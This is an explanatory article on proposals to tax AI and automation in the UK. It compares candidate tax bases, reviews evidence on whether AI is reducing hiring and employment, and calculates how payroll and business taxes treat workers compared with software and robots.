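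Christie quotes the International Federation of Robotics, which defines industrial robots as reprogrammable manipulators that move in three or more axes. Rototherm's welding arms would probably count, but its delivery robots probably wouldn't, because they carry things without manipulating them. Software certainly wouldn't count. A tax based on this definition would therefore cover the welding arms, which the welders chose for themselves, but not the form-filling program that worries Radclyffe.

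Christie suggests a looser test based on how closely the machine resembles a person doing a recognisable job. She would exempt a vending machine with a robotic arm, a household washing machine and a searchable database, but a neural network that questions and screens mortgage applicants might be taxable. Under this test, the macro and the self-checkout till look exempt, while Rototherm's AI "employees" look taxable because the company puts them on its organisation chart. But Rototherm could take them off the chart without changing what they do, and a bank could screen mortgage applicants with a conventional scoring formula that doesn't resemble a person.

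In *Navigating the future of work* (2024), Michael Ahn, who teaches public policy at the University of Massachusetts Boston, proposed giving legal personality to AI systems and robots that make autonomous decisions, much as the law already does for companies. They could then make contracts, be sued and pay tax themselves. Ahn accepts that governments can tax equipment without this change, but thinks legal personality would make the basis for the tax clearer. He leaves open whether the maker or the user should bear the cost. Reuven Avi-Yonah, a law professor at the University of Michigan, told Transformer that technology companies will probably put autonomous systems inside corporate shells anyway, to limit their own liability.

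Giving an AI system legal personality would create a taxpayer but little income to tax. A company pays tax on its profits, and an AI system inside a shell company would earn only what its owner chose to pay it, which would be very little. HMRC would still have to estimate a realistic salary for the machine. It would also have to decide how many legal persons there are when a thousand copies of the same model answer customers at once.

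An earlier European proposal, Delvaux's (2016) *Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, a draft report for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, dealt mainly with liability and safety. According to Digital Watch's *Draft report of the European Parliament proposes 'civil law rules' for robots*, it also proposed that smart robots be registered and that companies disclose their use of AI. A register might work for delivery robots, which a firm can count, but it would work badly for software that anyone in the office can download and delete the same day. In February 2017 the Parliament rejected a robot tax to support displaced workers, citing the risk to innovation. According to Abbott and Bogenschneider, Gates first called for a robot tax the next day.

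Abbott and Bogenschneider considered taxing machines less directly, by removing the tax deductions that firms claim for buying them. South Korea announced a mild version of this in 2017. Abbott and Bogenschneider would reduce the deductions once a firm passed a set level of automation, and they acknowledged that the Treasury would have to write detailed rules for measuring that level. This approach suits factories better than offices, because a firm that rents AI by the month owns no machine and claims no depreciation. It would lose nothing unless the rules also covered subscriptions.

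### The extra profit

A tax on profit does not require a definition of a robot. If automation makes a firm richer, the gain should appear in its accounts whatever technology produced it, and firms already file corporation tax returns. However, it is difficult to separate this gain from profit the firm made for other reasons.

Under a clause in Delvaux's draft, quoted in Social Europe's *Taxing The Robots?* (2017), companies might have to report "the extent and proportion of the contribution of robotics and AI" to their results for tax and social security purposes. British Rototherm would then have to decide how much of the year's profit came from the welding arms, how much from the welders who program them, and how much from a good order book. An auditor would have no way to test whatever figure an accountant produced.

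Abbott and Bogenschneider instead proposed a "corporate self-employment tax" based on the ratio of a firm's profits to what it pays its employees. If the ratio exceeded an industry standard, the firm would pay an extra tax, which the government would set to match the payroll taxes the firm had avoided.

A firm with a profit of £1 million and a payroll of £2 million has a profit-to-payroll ratio of 0.5. If it replaces £500,000 of payroll with software that costs £100,000, profit rises to £1.4 million, payroll falls to £1.5 million, and the ratio rises to 0.93. The formula works as intended here. But if the firm instead hands the same work to an outside contractor for £500,000, profit stays at £1 million while payroll still falls to £1.5 million, so the ratio rises to 0.67 even though people are doing all the work. Many ordinary businesses would also look automated by this measure, such as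 a landlord with a small office or a drug company whose profits come from a patent.

The formula covers a new firm that never hired anyone, but only if the firm makes a profit, so a loss-making firm that automates everything is not taxed. It also stops capturing automation once competitors catch up. If every firm in an industry buys the same software and cuts its prices, customers get the gain and profits return to normal, but the jobs are still gone. The industry standard creates a similar problem, because if all the firms automate together, the standard will rise with them and no firm will exceed it.

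Abbott and Bogenschneider chose to use profits because they thought a tax on sales would ruin discount shops, which sell a great deal at thin margins. The technology consultant William Meisel had proposed comparing sales with the number of employees, because companies can manipulate profits more easily than sales. Kobie writes that Starbucks, for example, had again paid no corporation tax in Britain the previous year, after payments for royalties and licences to other parts of the company left it with a loss. Firms that can move their ordinary profits abroad can do the same with profits from robots.

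Avi-Yonah thinks raising corporate taxes may be easier if the aim is to replace lost revenue. That would end the argument over what AI contributed, because every profitable company would pay, including those that have automated nothing. Casar responds, in the TaxProf Blog extract, that profits may have nothing to do with AI, whereas a tax on AI itself grows with AI use.

### Crude measures and fair ones

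The entries below show how the five tax bases apply to the awkward cases. The machine entries assume a legal definition limited to physical robots, including those on wheels, and the token entries follow Casar's design.

| Case | Dismissed worker | Unit of labour | Tokens | Machine | Extra profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet macro | Only if someone is dismissed | Taxed | Free | Free | Only if profits rise |
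| Self-checkout till | Free if cashiers leave by choice | Unclear: the customer does the work | Free | Free, unless the law names tills | Only if profits rise |
| Rototherm's AI "employees" | Free without dismissals | Taxed | Taxed if they use a language model | Free | Only if profits rise |
| Rototherm's delivery robots | Free without dismissals | Taxed | Probably free | Taxed | Only if profits rise |
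| Chatbot that doubles a clerk's output | Free | Taxed | Taxed | Free | Only if profits rise |
| New firm that never hired | Free | Taxed | Taxed if it buys AI | Taxed if it buys robots | Taxed once profitable |
| Open-weight model run in-house | Only if someone is dismissed | Taxed | Taxed only if used to cut staff costs | Free | Only if profits rise |

Taxing AI by the unit of labour would cover the most automation and come closest to what Radclyffe described, but nobody can measure that unit. Tokens are easy to measure, but taxing them would miss most older automation, such as self-checkout tills and macros. That may be acceptable, because those have been around for decades and Radclyffe objects to the speed at which AI is arriving in offices.

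Kobie objects that accountants will find a way round any of these taxes. If the government taxes spending on bots, for instance, she expects firms to move the spending to another line of the accounts. This objection is stronger against some tax bases than others. A firm can easily change the reason it gives for a redundancy, or its estimate of how many hours the software saved, because it holds most of the evidence. An invoice for tokens is harder to falsify because it involves a second company, the supplier, which wants to be paid in full. The two companies could still disguise part of the price as consultancy or technical support, but HMRC has long experience of arguments about what an invoice is for.

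The best argument for a token tax is that no official has to decide why a worker left, or whether a chatbot is a colleague or a tool. But the tax also falls on harmless use. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who supports Casar's bill, plays this down, arguing in *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) that the tax will raise little if the predictions of mass job losses turn out to be wrong. That would be true only if people also used little AI. They may well buy enormous quantities of tokens to plan holidays, translate letters and search for new drugs, without putting anybody out of work. The harm would be small at a rate of 2 or 3 percent, but serious at one high enough to protect a clerk's job.

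In *High tech leader demands restraints on AI*, Gates says he wants to spare the "purely beneficial uses of AI", such as making medicine and education cheaper. But a hospital that uses AI to type up patients' notes makes medicine cheaper partly by employing fewer typists. The government could exempt the hospital and tax an insurer for the same software by basing the tax on the type of customer, which is workable but would leave the hospital's typists unprotected. If it based the tax on the purpose of each use instead, officials would again have to judge motives.

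Casar's bill has this problem with open-weight models, which may have no seller to tax. The company that runs the model pays instead, but only if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs. A firm running a model on its own computers would therefore have to tell the tax authorities that it had installed AI to save on staff, much as New York asked employers to do with its checkbox.

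## Is AI already taking jobs?

Protecting jobs is a reason for such a tax only if AI displaces workers. Radclyffe told the BBC that each monthly bill his company sends is "a job from the economy gone". He also made a weaker claim, which Thomas reports too, that firms using AI are not necessarily cutting jobs but are hiring fewer people. The evidence up to late 2026 gives little support to the first claim and supports the second fairly well, though it is unclear how much of the reduced hiring is due to AI.

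### What a bill can show

AI can take over a clerk's task without anyone losing a job. The employer may then leave a vacancy unfilled or dismiss someone, but total employment falls only if the people affected find no other work and no new jobs appear elsewhere.

Radclyffe's 20-second spreadsheet is good evidence that software can automate a task. His remark about recruitment is second-hand evidence that his customers leave vacancies unfilled. He offered no evidence of dismissals. His phrase "a job from the economy gone" describes a fall in total employment, which no supplier can determine from its own invoices.

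The invoices measure time. At Radclyffe's price, a bill of about £2,065 covers 162.5 human-equivalent hours. That is a month's work for one full-time clerk, but the customer may have saved those hours across a whole department. At British Rototherm, some staff whose work the company automated have kept their jobs and retrained for other parts of the business.

AI can also create more work for people by lowering prices. In *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work* (Singh, 2026), Klein Teeselink, an economist at King's College London, gives the example of a freelance researcher who sells ten pieces of research a year at $10,000 each. AI then halves the time each piece takes, and competition halves the price. Meeting demand would now take one and a quarter researchers if customers bought 25 pieces a year, but only three-quarters of a researcher if they bought 15.

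Economists call this response to price the elasticity of demand, and Klein Teeselink says they know little about which jobs have a high elasticity. Demand for form-filling is probably inelastic, because a company fills in a compliance questionnaire only when it receives one. Demand for contract bids may be more elastic, since a faster bidding team can enter more competitions.

### Job adverts and junior staff in Britain

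Radclyffe was right that British firms are recruiting less. Vacancies have nearly halved since their 2022 peak, according to *Canaries in the column?* (Schlicht, 2026), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog. In November Clare Lombardelli, who sits on the Bank's interest rate committee, called the jobs market "stuck in low gear" (Norman, 2026, *Bank of England warns youth jobs crisis risks leaving 'lasting scars'*). She blamed weak hiring, not firing, and said young people made up about 40 percent of the unemployed (Financial News, 2026, *Lombardelli says UK jobs market is cooling through weak hiring, not firing*).

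To find out how much of this is due to AI, researchers sort jobs by "exposure", roughly the share of a job's tasks that AI could do. They then check whether hiring has fallen further in more exposed jobs since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

Klein Teeselink scored occupations by the fraction of their tasks that AI could do in half the usual time, then scored each British firm by averaging across its staff. PoliticsHome reports that he used millions of job postings and LinkedIn profiles from 2021 to 2025. More and less exposed firms followed the same trend until ChatGPT appeared, then gradually diverged. Highly exposed firms reduced total employment by 4.5 percent on average and junior posts by 5.8 percent. They also became 16.3 percentage points less likely to post new vacancies.

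This is the best British evidence for Radclyffe's view, but Klein Teeselink reads it cautiously. His scores measure what AI could do in a firm, not whether the firm has bought any. He suspects that some firms have stopped hiring because they don't know whether they will need people in a few years, not because they have automated the work. A charge on AI use would raise no money from such a firm and might not persuade it to hire.

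He also found the effect almost entirely in high-wage industries and occupations. In low-wage ones, exposed and less exposed jobs fared much the same. This weakens the case for a flat charge set at the National Living Wage, because such a charge does most to protect the lowest-paid work.

Two Bank of England employees studied online job adverts instead of firms, and their results point more towards clerical work. Schlicht found that adverts fell by 15 percent in the third of occupations most exposed to AI, 10 percent in the middle third and 6 percent in the least exposed. Adverts for customer service fell by 23 percent and those for administration by 22 percent. Egan (2026), in *Generative AI*, compared adverts with their level in mid-2022 and found a drop of almost 40 percent in the most exposed fifth of jobs, more than double the drop in the least exposed. Schlicht's figures are probably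 smaller because they are based on year-on-year changes.

Job adverts fell 15 percent in the jobs most exposed to AI, but they also fell 6 percent in the least exposed. If adverts for the most exposed jobs would have fallen 6 percent without AI, then AI could account for at most 9 of the 15 percentage points.

Other estimates are of a similar size. *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025), by Henseke and colleagues, estimated that British job postings in mid-2025 were 5.5 percent lower than they would have been if earlier hiring patterns had continued. Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey analysed hundreds of millions of postings in 39 countries and found that postings fell by an average of 6.1 percent in highly exposed occupations such as basic administration and data entry, according to King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026).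 They also found that pay tends to rise when AI takes over a job's easy tasks, because fewer people can do the harder work that remains, and tends to fall when AI takes over the hard tasks, because more people qualify.

Serôdio, however, reports in *Are we worrying about the wrong workers?* that employment in the most exposed British occupations has grown by 5 to 10 percent since ChatGPT's release, depending on how exposure is measured. This rules out the idea that exposed occupations as a whole are already shrinking. It doesn't refute the studies of adverts, because an occupation can keep its staff, or even grow, while advertising less. It doesn't refute Klein Teeselink either, who compares exposed firms with other firms, not with their own past.

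### What employers report

Researchers can also ask firms what AI has done to their workforce. The Office for National Statistics found that 21 percent of UK businesses used AI in June 2025, about twice the share in September 2023, according to Senedd Research's *What could AI technologies mean for the Welsh economy?* (2025). Egan cites a later official figure of 23 percent and adds that only 4 percent of the firms using AI had cut staff because of it, which is fewer than one in a hundred of all UK firms.

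Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in Britain, the United States, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. They found that 71 percent of British firms used AI, far above the official figure. Such estimates vary widely, which they think is probably due to differences in timing, wording and samples. They counted everything from text generation to robotics as AI.

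Eighty-nine percent of the British executives said AI had not affected employment at their firm over the previous three years. The rest chose from ranges, such as a fall of up to 5 percent. The researchers gave each range a typical value and estimated an average fall of 0.14 percent for Britain, or about one job in 700. The largest falls were in hotels and restaurants and in transport and storage, not in the office work that worries Radclyffe.

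An average of 0.14 percent is hard to reconcile with Klein Teeselink's 4.5 percent, even considering that his figure covers only highly exposed firms. The executives could report only the effects they had noticed. A manager who leaves a post empty because money is tight, then finds that the team copes with a chatbot's help, may well answer that AI had no impact. Klein Teeselink's method would capture that lost post, but also the effects of anything else that happened to exposed firms after 2022. The survey therefore probably understates AI's effect, while his estimate may overstate it.

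Firms also report creating jobs. Senedd Research describes a survey of over 1,000 British firms for the Pissarides Review, a study of technology and work. Of the firms that had adopted new technologies, 78 percent said they had created jobs and 55 percent said they had replaced or eliminated some, so at least 33 percent reported both. The percentages count firms, not jobs, so they can't show whether more jobs were created or lost.

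### Evidence from other countries

The most widely cited study of young workers is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) of Stanford University. They used records from the largest payroll software provider in the United States, which count people in work rather than job adverts. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to other workers since generative AI came into wide use. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such fall. Yotzov and colleagues report that a later version of the study puts the fall among young workers at 16 percent.

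The 16 percent fall is relative to the comparison group, so it doesn't mean that 16 of every 100 jobs were lost. If employment had grown by 10 percent in the comparison group, it would have fallen by about 8 percent in the exposed jobs. The study's great strength is that it controls for shocks to each firm, so a company that lost customers and stopped hiring in every department would not produce the gap. But a slump in demand for programmers at every company could produce it, whether or not AI caused the slump.

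Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that chatbots had near-zero effects on earnings and employment in Denmark as of 2024, for both workers and workplaces, according to a summary by Yotzov and colleagues. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites their study alongside an American one that also found no clear link between AI and total employment. Neither result contradicts the Stanford study, because people in their early twenties make up a small part of the workforce and job losses among them can fail to show up in an average over all workers. The Danish data also stop before the AI agents of 2025 and 2026, which can carry out long tasks with little supervision.

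A European Central Bank study of 5,000 eurozone firms found that those that adopted AI were 4 percent more likely to hire, according to The Spectator's *The surprising truth about AI and jobs* (2026). If half of the other firms were hiring, 52 percent of the AI users would be. The difference is small, and AI may not be its cause. Yotzov and colleagues found that British firms using AI tend to be larger, more productive and better-paying than the rest, and such firms might well be hiring anyway.

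The clearest job losses are in narrow kinds of work. Four months after ChatGPT's release, writing jobs on one online freelance platform had fallen by 2 percent and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2 percent, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Another study, which Yotzov and colleagues cite, found that demand for freelance writing and translation fell by 20 to 50 percent while demand for machine learning programming rose by 24 percent. A client can drop a freelance writer without a redundancy process, so losses would show up first in freelance work.

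### Why the studies disagree

Exposure measures are part of the trouble. The government's AI Economics Institute (2026) points out that they assess what AI might be able to do, and that a fuller picture needs evidence on how firms actually use it. Schlicht tried to close this gap by combining several exposure measures and checking the result against firms' reported use of AI. The combined measure matched reported use well, but the check covered only about 15 industries, and the main result is based on 26 broad groups of occupations.

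When Schlicht compared whole industries instead of occupations, the link between exposure and vacancies disappeared. Schlicht attributes this to the very different jobs within each industry. Professional services, for instance, includes both accountants and people who look after buildings. This explanation is reasonable, but it also means the finding depends on how the researcher groups the data.

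Jobs exposed to AI may also decline more in any downturn. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) calls this a central concern in the research. High interest rates discourage firms from expanding, and the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) described weak demand for labour in July, when the Bank's main rate was 3.75 percent. If banks and software companies cut back faster than care homes when rates are high, the decline in their exposed jobs will look as if AI caused it.

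The timing gives some support to this explanation. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* describes a study by Iscenko and Millet, which found that postings for jobs highly exposed to AI peaked in spring 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT came out. Postings for junior and senior roles then fell roughly in parallel. If AI were mainly replacing beginners, postings for junior roles should have fallen faster.

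The number of young employees could fall this much because of a general hiring freeze, which can look as if it targets young people even when it doesn't. Suppose a firm has 40 employees aged 22 to 25. Each year ten turn 26, and the firm hires ten 22-year-olds to replace them. If it halves its hiring for two years, the group shrinks by a quarter, from 40 to 30, although nobody has lost a job. Older age groups barely change, because few of their members are new hires.

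British figures show a similar pattern. 凤凰网's *波士顿咨询最新研究* (2026), a Chinese report on a Boston Consulting Group analysis, says the number of 18- to 24-year-old employees fell by 30 percent in information and communications and by 10 percent in finance between late 2022 and the end of 2025. The two industries lost about 45,000 young employees between them, while the number in work across the whole economy hardly changed. The group's Raoul Ruparel thought AI might be one cause but was unlikely to be the only one, because most of the fall came in 2023 and 2024, when the tools were weaker.

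Ruparel also mentioned remote working, which makes beginners harder to train. Schlicht takes this rival explanation seriously because finance, technology and professional services have both the jobs most exposed to AI and the greatest shift to working from home. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) describes the same overlap in France. Jobs that can be done entirely on a screen are easier to do from home and to give to software, so researchers struggle to separate the two effects.

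Labour costs have also risen. The Bank of England's Decision Maker Panel, a survey of finance chiefs, found more firms cutting staff because of the April 2025 rise in employer national insurance than because of increases in the National Living Wage. The tax rise came too late to explain the falls of 2023 and 2024. Catherine Mann, another member of the Bank's rate-setting committee, has linked youth unemployment to higher minimum wages for younger workers, according to GPA's *[UK] Bank of England links minimum wage increase to youth unemployment* (2026). Higher minimum wages may matter in shops and restaurants, but they hardly explain a shortage of junior posts in banking, where pay is well above the minimum.

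These problems bias the results in different directions. In studies that compare exposed with less exposed jobs, a downturn in finance and technology may look like an effect of AI. Studies that compare firms using AI with other firms may attribute growth to AI that those firms would have had anyway. This is one reason King's College London could find a loss while the European Central Bank found a gain, and neither figure is a safe basis for setting a tax.

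### Wales and Cardiff

Radclyffe fears for office workers in Cardiff and warned that places like south Wales risked repeating the painful industrial transitions of the past. The British studies cover the UK as a whole, so any conclusion about Cardiff rests mainly on the kinds of jobs people do there. If the city's employers behave like those elsewhere, adverts for its administrative and customer service jobs should be among those that have fallen most.

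The Cardiffian's *'One in five Cardiff jobs could be taken by robots'* (2018) reported a forecast by the think tank Centre for Cities that 20.4 percent of the city's jobs were in occupations likely to shrink because of automation. The forecast was made almost five years before ChatGPT's release, and it covered jobs at risk, not jobs already lost.

Senedd Research, the Welsh parliament's research service, cites a Trades Union Congress poll in which 60 percent of Welsh respondents worried about how AI and other new technologies would affect their jobs. It also cites an Institute for Public Policy Research estimate that generative AI puts 4.4 million British jobs at risk, or 8 million in the worst case. The institute expects administrative roles, held mostly by women, to be affected first. Neither the poll nor the estimate measures how many jobs have already been lost in Wales.

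AI adoption may be slower in Wales. In a 2024 survey described by Senedd Research, more than half of Welsh businesses were not confident about applying new AI technologies. Slower adoption might delay job losses, but it offers limited protection to back-office staff whose employers make technology decisions in London or New York.

Radclyffe's comparison with past industrial change also has a weakness, because a fall in hiring is harder to notice than redundancies. When a colliery or steelworks closes, everyone can count the jobs lost. If a hundred offices in Cardiff each hire one fewer trainee, the city loses a hundred openings, but no single event draws attention to the loss. Officials would need regular figures on entry-level hiring by city and occupation to notice it. Without those figures, a charge meant to give the government time to respond would work poorly.

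### Hiring, dismissals and total employment

*Generative AI*, a French study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues published in October 2026, looked at hiring, departures and total employment together. It found that since the end of 2022, permanent hires of young people had fallen more in the occupations where AI can most easily do or assist with the work. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* put the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year among people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts were also ending, and firms that used AI heavily employed about as many people as other firms.

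All this can be true at once. A firm of 100 people that loses and replaces 15 one year and ten the next still employs 100, but it hires five fewer applicants in the second year. The people who lose out are outside the firm, as Radclyffe suggested, even though the economy has not lost a job. AI may not be the cause, since employees tend to stay put when jobs are scarce, which leaves employers with fewer posts to fill.

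There is much less evidence of dismissals. In Britain, both Lombardelli's account and the official survey suggest that firms are mostly adjusting to AI by hiring less. Barclays said in October that it would cut 5,000 jobs as it adopted AI, and American employers have blamed AI for many more cuts. But the reasons companies give are unreliable, and one bank's announcement can't show what is happening across the economy.

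The national studies from Denmark and the United States found no clear effect on total employment, and the exposed occupations in Britain have grown. The UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026) concluded in January that the evidence did not yet clearly answer many of the most important policy questions. Most of the data also stop in 2025 or early 2026, and AI has become considerably more capable since then.

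Employers expect a larger effect. The British executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed thought AI would reduce employment at their firms by 1.4 percent over three years, up from 0.8 percent when the Bank of England asked in early 2025. They expected about two-thirds of the reduction to come from hiring fewer people. In a firm of 1,000, that would mean roughly nine fewer hires and five more departures. French firms also expect moderate job losses over the next three years, according to Genre and Parpais's survey of about 7,000 of them, *L'IA s'installe dans les entreprises françaises* (2026).

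These forecasts leave out jobs at firms that don't exist yet, and executives may misjudge such a fast-changing technology. Still, the forecasts are a better fit for Radclyffe's account of firms that shrink by not recruiting than for his remark about jobs already gone. For now, his charge would mainly be a precaution against losses that employers expect, since nobody has measured an economy-wide loss of jobs to AI.

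## Does the tax system favour machines over workers?

Radclyffe's demand for a "level playing field" does not depend on proof that AI has destroyed jobs, since a tax bias towards machines would be worth correcting anyway. The size of the charge depends on whether "level" means equal taxes on the worker and the machine or an equal total cost to the employer.

Radclyffe's comments to the BBC could mean either equal tax or equal cost, but in his June column he leaned towards equal tax, complaining about lost income tax and national insurance. A cheap machine could still cost less than a worker under equal tax, while equal cost would cancel its whole price advantage, including any part that comes from good engineering.

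### The tax on an hour of work

Radclyffe gave no figure for the missing tax, but HMRC's *Rates and thresholds for employers 2026 to 2027* contains the rates needed to work one out. Someone who works 1,950 hours a year at £12.71 an hour earns about £24,785. On that pay the state collects:

- £2,443 in income tax, at 20 percent of earnings above £12,570,
- £977 in employee national insurance, at 8 percent of the same slice,
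- £2,968 in employer national insurance, at 15 percent of earnings above £5,000.

The total is about £6,390 a year, or £3.28 for each hour worked. A charge meant only to replace lost tax would therefore be about a quarter of a full minimum-wage charge, or £246 on the spreadsheet for which Radclyffe would bill £953.

Employers must usually also pay at least 3 percent of earnings above £6,240 into a workplace pension, which adds about 29p an hour to the cost of this clerk. That money belongs to the clerk, so the state doesn't lose it when the job goes. The state gives up revenue on pensions because employers owe no national insurance on their contributions, as Forvis Mazars' *Autumn Budget 2025 summary* (2025) notes, and workers get tax relief on theirs. Relief on the clerk's own minimum contribution would bring the £3.28 down to about £3.18.

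The sum varies a good deal between workers. Employers pay no national insurance on the first £50,270 earned by anyone under 21. Eligible employers can also take £10,500 a year off their total bill, enough to cover the contributions for three full-time staff on the National Living Wage.

| Full-time worker | Tax per hour | Share of pay |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 19, on the legal minimum of £10.85 | £1.23 | 11% |
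| On £12.71, where the allowance covers employer national insurance | £1.75 | 14% |
| On £12.71, with no reliefs | £3.28 | 26% |
| On £30 | £11.30 | 38% |

A flat charge of £12.71 would match the lost tax only for someone earning about £63,300 a year. It would be nearly four times too high for the clerk and slightly too low for a senior solicitor. To replace the lost revenue, the charge would have to rise with the pay of the person replaced.

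The gap between worker and machine will also widen without any new decision by ministers. The Treasury is freezing the thresholds for income tax and national insurance, including the £5,000 threshold for employers, until April 2031, according to its *Budget 2025 Policy Costings* (2025). When the National Living Wage rises to £13.21 next April, the state will collect 43p in tax for each extra pound of pay. Tax on an hour of the clerk's work will rise by 6.6 percent, to £3.49, while pay rises by 3.9 percent.

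### What tips the employer's decision

The £3.28 that the Treasury loses overstates how far tax pushes the employer towards software, because the employer can't legally pay the clerk less than £12.71 an hour. If the government abolished income tax, the clerk would take home more, but the employer would still pay £14.23 an hour, including national insurance. At the minimum wage, only the employer's own £1.52 of tax affects the choice. Better-paid staff can negotiate, so their employers may bear part of their income tax by paying higher salaries.

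Radclyffe's own price of £12.71 is £1.52 below the cost of that clerk. Leaving pensions aside, his customer's whole saving is the payroll tax, so his product is a clear example of the bias he criticises.

Cheaper software is a different case. The sums below are charges per human-equivalent hour, for software that replaces the same clerk.

| What "level" means | Software at £5 | Software at £12.71 |
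|---|---|---|
| The same rate of tax | £1.50 | £3.80 |
| The same tax in pounds | £3.28 | £3.28 |
| The same total cost | £9.23 | £1.52 |
| A full minimum-wage charge, for comparison | £12.71 | £12.71 |

The top row is derived from the clerk's take-home pay of £10.96, to which tax adds 30 percent to give the employer's cost for the hour. Economists who want taxes not to influence business decisions would usually start with that row. A charge that equalised total cost would have to differ for each supplier and rise whenever a supplier cut its price, leaving suppliers little reason to become cheaper. None of the three versions comes to £12.71 at either price.

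### What firms pay on software and robots

In November 2025 the MP Neil Duncan-Jordan asked the Treasury whether it had considered a tax equivalent to employer national insurance for each AI agent doing work people used to do. Guido Fawkes' *MP Suggests Tax Hike on Any Business Using AI* (2025), a post on a right-wing political blog, quotes the minister's reply that it was not clear what the tax would be based on, because AI agents "do not receive earnings". The reply describes current law accurately.

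Firms pay value added tax (VAT) on software, but most VAT-registered firms reclaim it. *Britain needs a new tax settlement for the age of AI*, an article in the Labour-leaning magazine Progress, compares the 20 percent VAT on an AI subscription with an average "tax wedge" of 31.4 percent on employees in 2025. The wedge is all the tax on a job as a share of what the employer pays; for the clerk on £12.71 it is 23 percent. For firms that reclaim the VAT, the article understates the gap.

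Banks and insurers are an exception, because most financial services are exempt from VAT and a firm that charges none on its sales generally can't reclaim it on its purchases. A bank that bought Radclyffe's software at £12.71 an hour would pay up to £15.25 including VAT, against £14.23 for the clerk, so the tax system would favour the person. This is awkward for his argument, since banks and insurers employ many of the white-collar workers he worries about, though at £5 an hour the software would be much cheaper than the clerk even with VAT. Buying from abroad doesn't avoid the tax, and from April 2027 overseas suppliers will have to register and charge it when the customer is not VAT-registered, according to BDO's *How will the 2026 Budget affect your plans?* (2026).

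Corporation tax treats wages and software subscriptions the same way. A company deducts both from its profit before tax, so at the main rate of 25 percent, £10,000 spent on either saves £2,500 of tax.

The tax system used to put robots at a disadvantage because firms had to spread the deduction for them over many years. Companies can now deduct the full price of most new machinery at once under full expensing, which is described in Hawsons' *Autumn Budget Summary 2025* (2025). Robots that a business buys to rent out generally don't qualify. The owner of a £10,000 rental robot can deduct £4,000 in the first year and £840 in the next, under the rules in HMRC's *New first-year allowance and main rate of writing-down allowances* (2025). According to EY's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026), the Budget of 28 October 2026 kept full expensing and left tax rates on employment income unchanged. It also raised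 the first-year deduction for other equipment to 50 percent from January 2027, but reduced the deductions for later years.

Full expensing treats robots the same way as wages, which firms have always deducted at once. It favours machines only when compared with a rule that spreads the deduction over the robot's working life, because deducting the full cost immediately is like getting an interest-free loan from the state. For a £10,000 robot that lasts five years, the loan is worth about £230 at 5 percent interest, or 2 percent of the price. Employer national insurance adds 12 percent to the clerk's wage, so payroll tax is a much larger source of bias.

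*Does the Tax Code Favor Robots?*, an essay on American law, makes a similar point about baselines. An income tax applies to the returns on saving as well as to wages, and the American code taxes capital too lightly by that standard. It taxes capital too heavily by the standard of a consumption tax, which doesn't tax those returns until people spend them. The essay argues that people who call the code biased have often chosen a baseline without saying so.

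### The American estimates

The best-known evidence of bias comes from the United States. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, compared effective tax rates, meaning the share of an investment's return, or of the cost of labour, that goes in tax after all reliefs. Brookings' *Does the U.S. tax code favor automation?* puts their rate for labour above 28.5 percent. Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers*, a critical reply from a think tank, cites 25 percent for labour over four decades. For equipment, software and buildings, it cites a fall from 15 percent in the 1990s to about 5 percent over the past 20 years.

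Britain shows the same pattern. Suppose a company buys a robot for £10,000, earns £11,000 from it a year later and scraps it. With full expensing, it saves £2,500 of tax at the start and pays £2,750 at the end. It puts in £7,500 and gets back £8,250, a return of 10 percent, the same as it would have earned with no tax. The effective tax rate on a robot bought from the company's own funds is therefore zero, against 23 percent on the clerk. The comparison is less useful for office AI, because the customer rents the software and the expensive machinery is in someone else's data centre, often under another country's tax rules.

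Acemoglu and his co-authors are concerned about the bias because it can lead firms to replace workers with machines that cost more than the workers' wages. If a machine costs £13.50 for each hour of the clerk's work, the firm saves 73p by switching, but the Treasury loses £1.52 of employer national insurance, so the two together are 79p worse off. Without the tax, the firm would have kept the clerk at £12.71. Acemoglu and his co-authors think much recent American automation has similarly brought small gains in productivity and a real loss of work. They estimate that moving from the tax system of the 2010s to the best possible taxes on labour and capital would raise employment by 4.02 percent and workers' share of national income by 0.78 percentage points.

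Acemoglu and colleagues propose a tax on automation only as a fallback if the government can't fully reform the main taxes. They find that smaller reforms would then raise employment by 1.14 to 1.96 percent, and that an extra tax on automation would help by stopping firms from replacing workers with machines when this saves very little. Tax Foundation objects that the paper leaves out what workers go on to do after a self-checkout till takes over their work at the cash desk. The objection is fair if those workers find work of similar value.

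Neither side of that dispute was considering a case like Radclyffe's 20-second spreadsheet. Software at £5 an hour saves a firm £9.23 on the clerk, and would still save £7.71 if the government abolished employer national insurance, so the firm would switch even under a neutral tax system. The American argument supports a modest charge on software that is only slightly cheaper than a person, but gives little support to a large charge on software that is much cheaper.

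### The tax that AI companies pay

Radclyffe's complaint about public revenue leaves out the tax that others pay when software replaces a clerk. If the firm keeps its £9.23 saving as profit, corporation tax at 25 percent takes £2.31 of it, about 70 percent of the £3.28 the state has lost. If the supplier spent all of its £5 on British engineers earning £30 an hour, the Treasury would collect another £1.66 and end up ahead. *Does the Tax Code Favor Robots?* stresses the tax on engineers, arguing that a robot embodies the labour of the engineers who made it and that the tax system often treats those engineers less favourably than the workers they threaten to displace. The essay finds little support for the claim that automation will erode the tax base.

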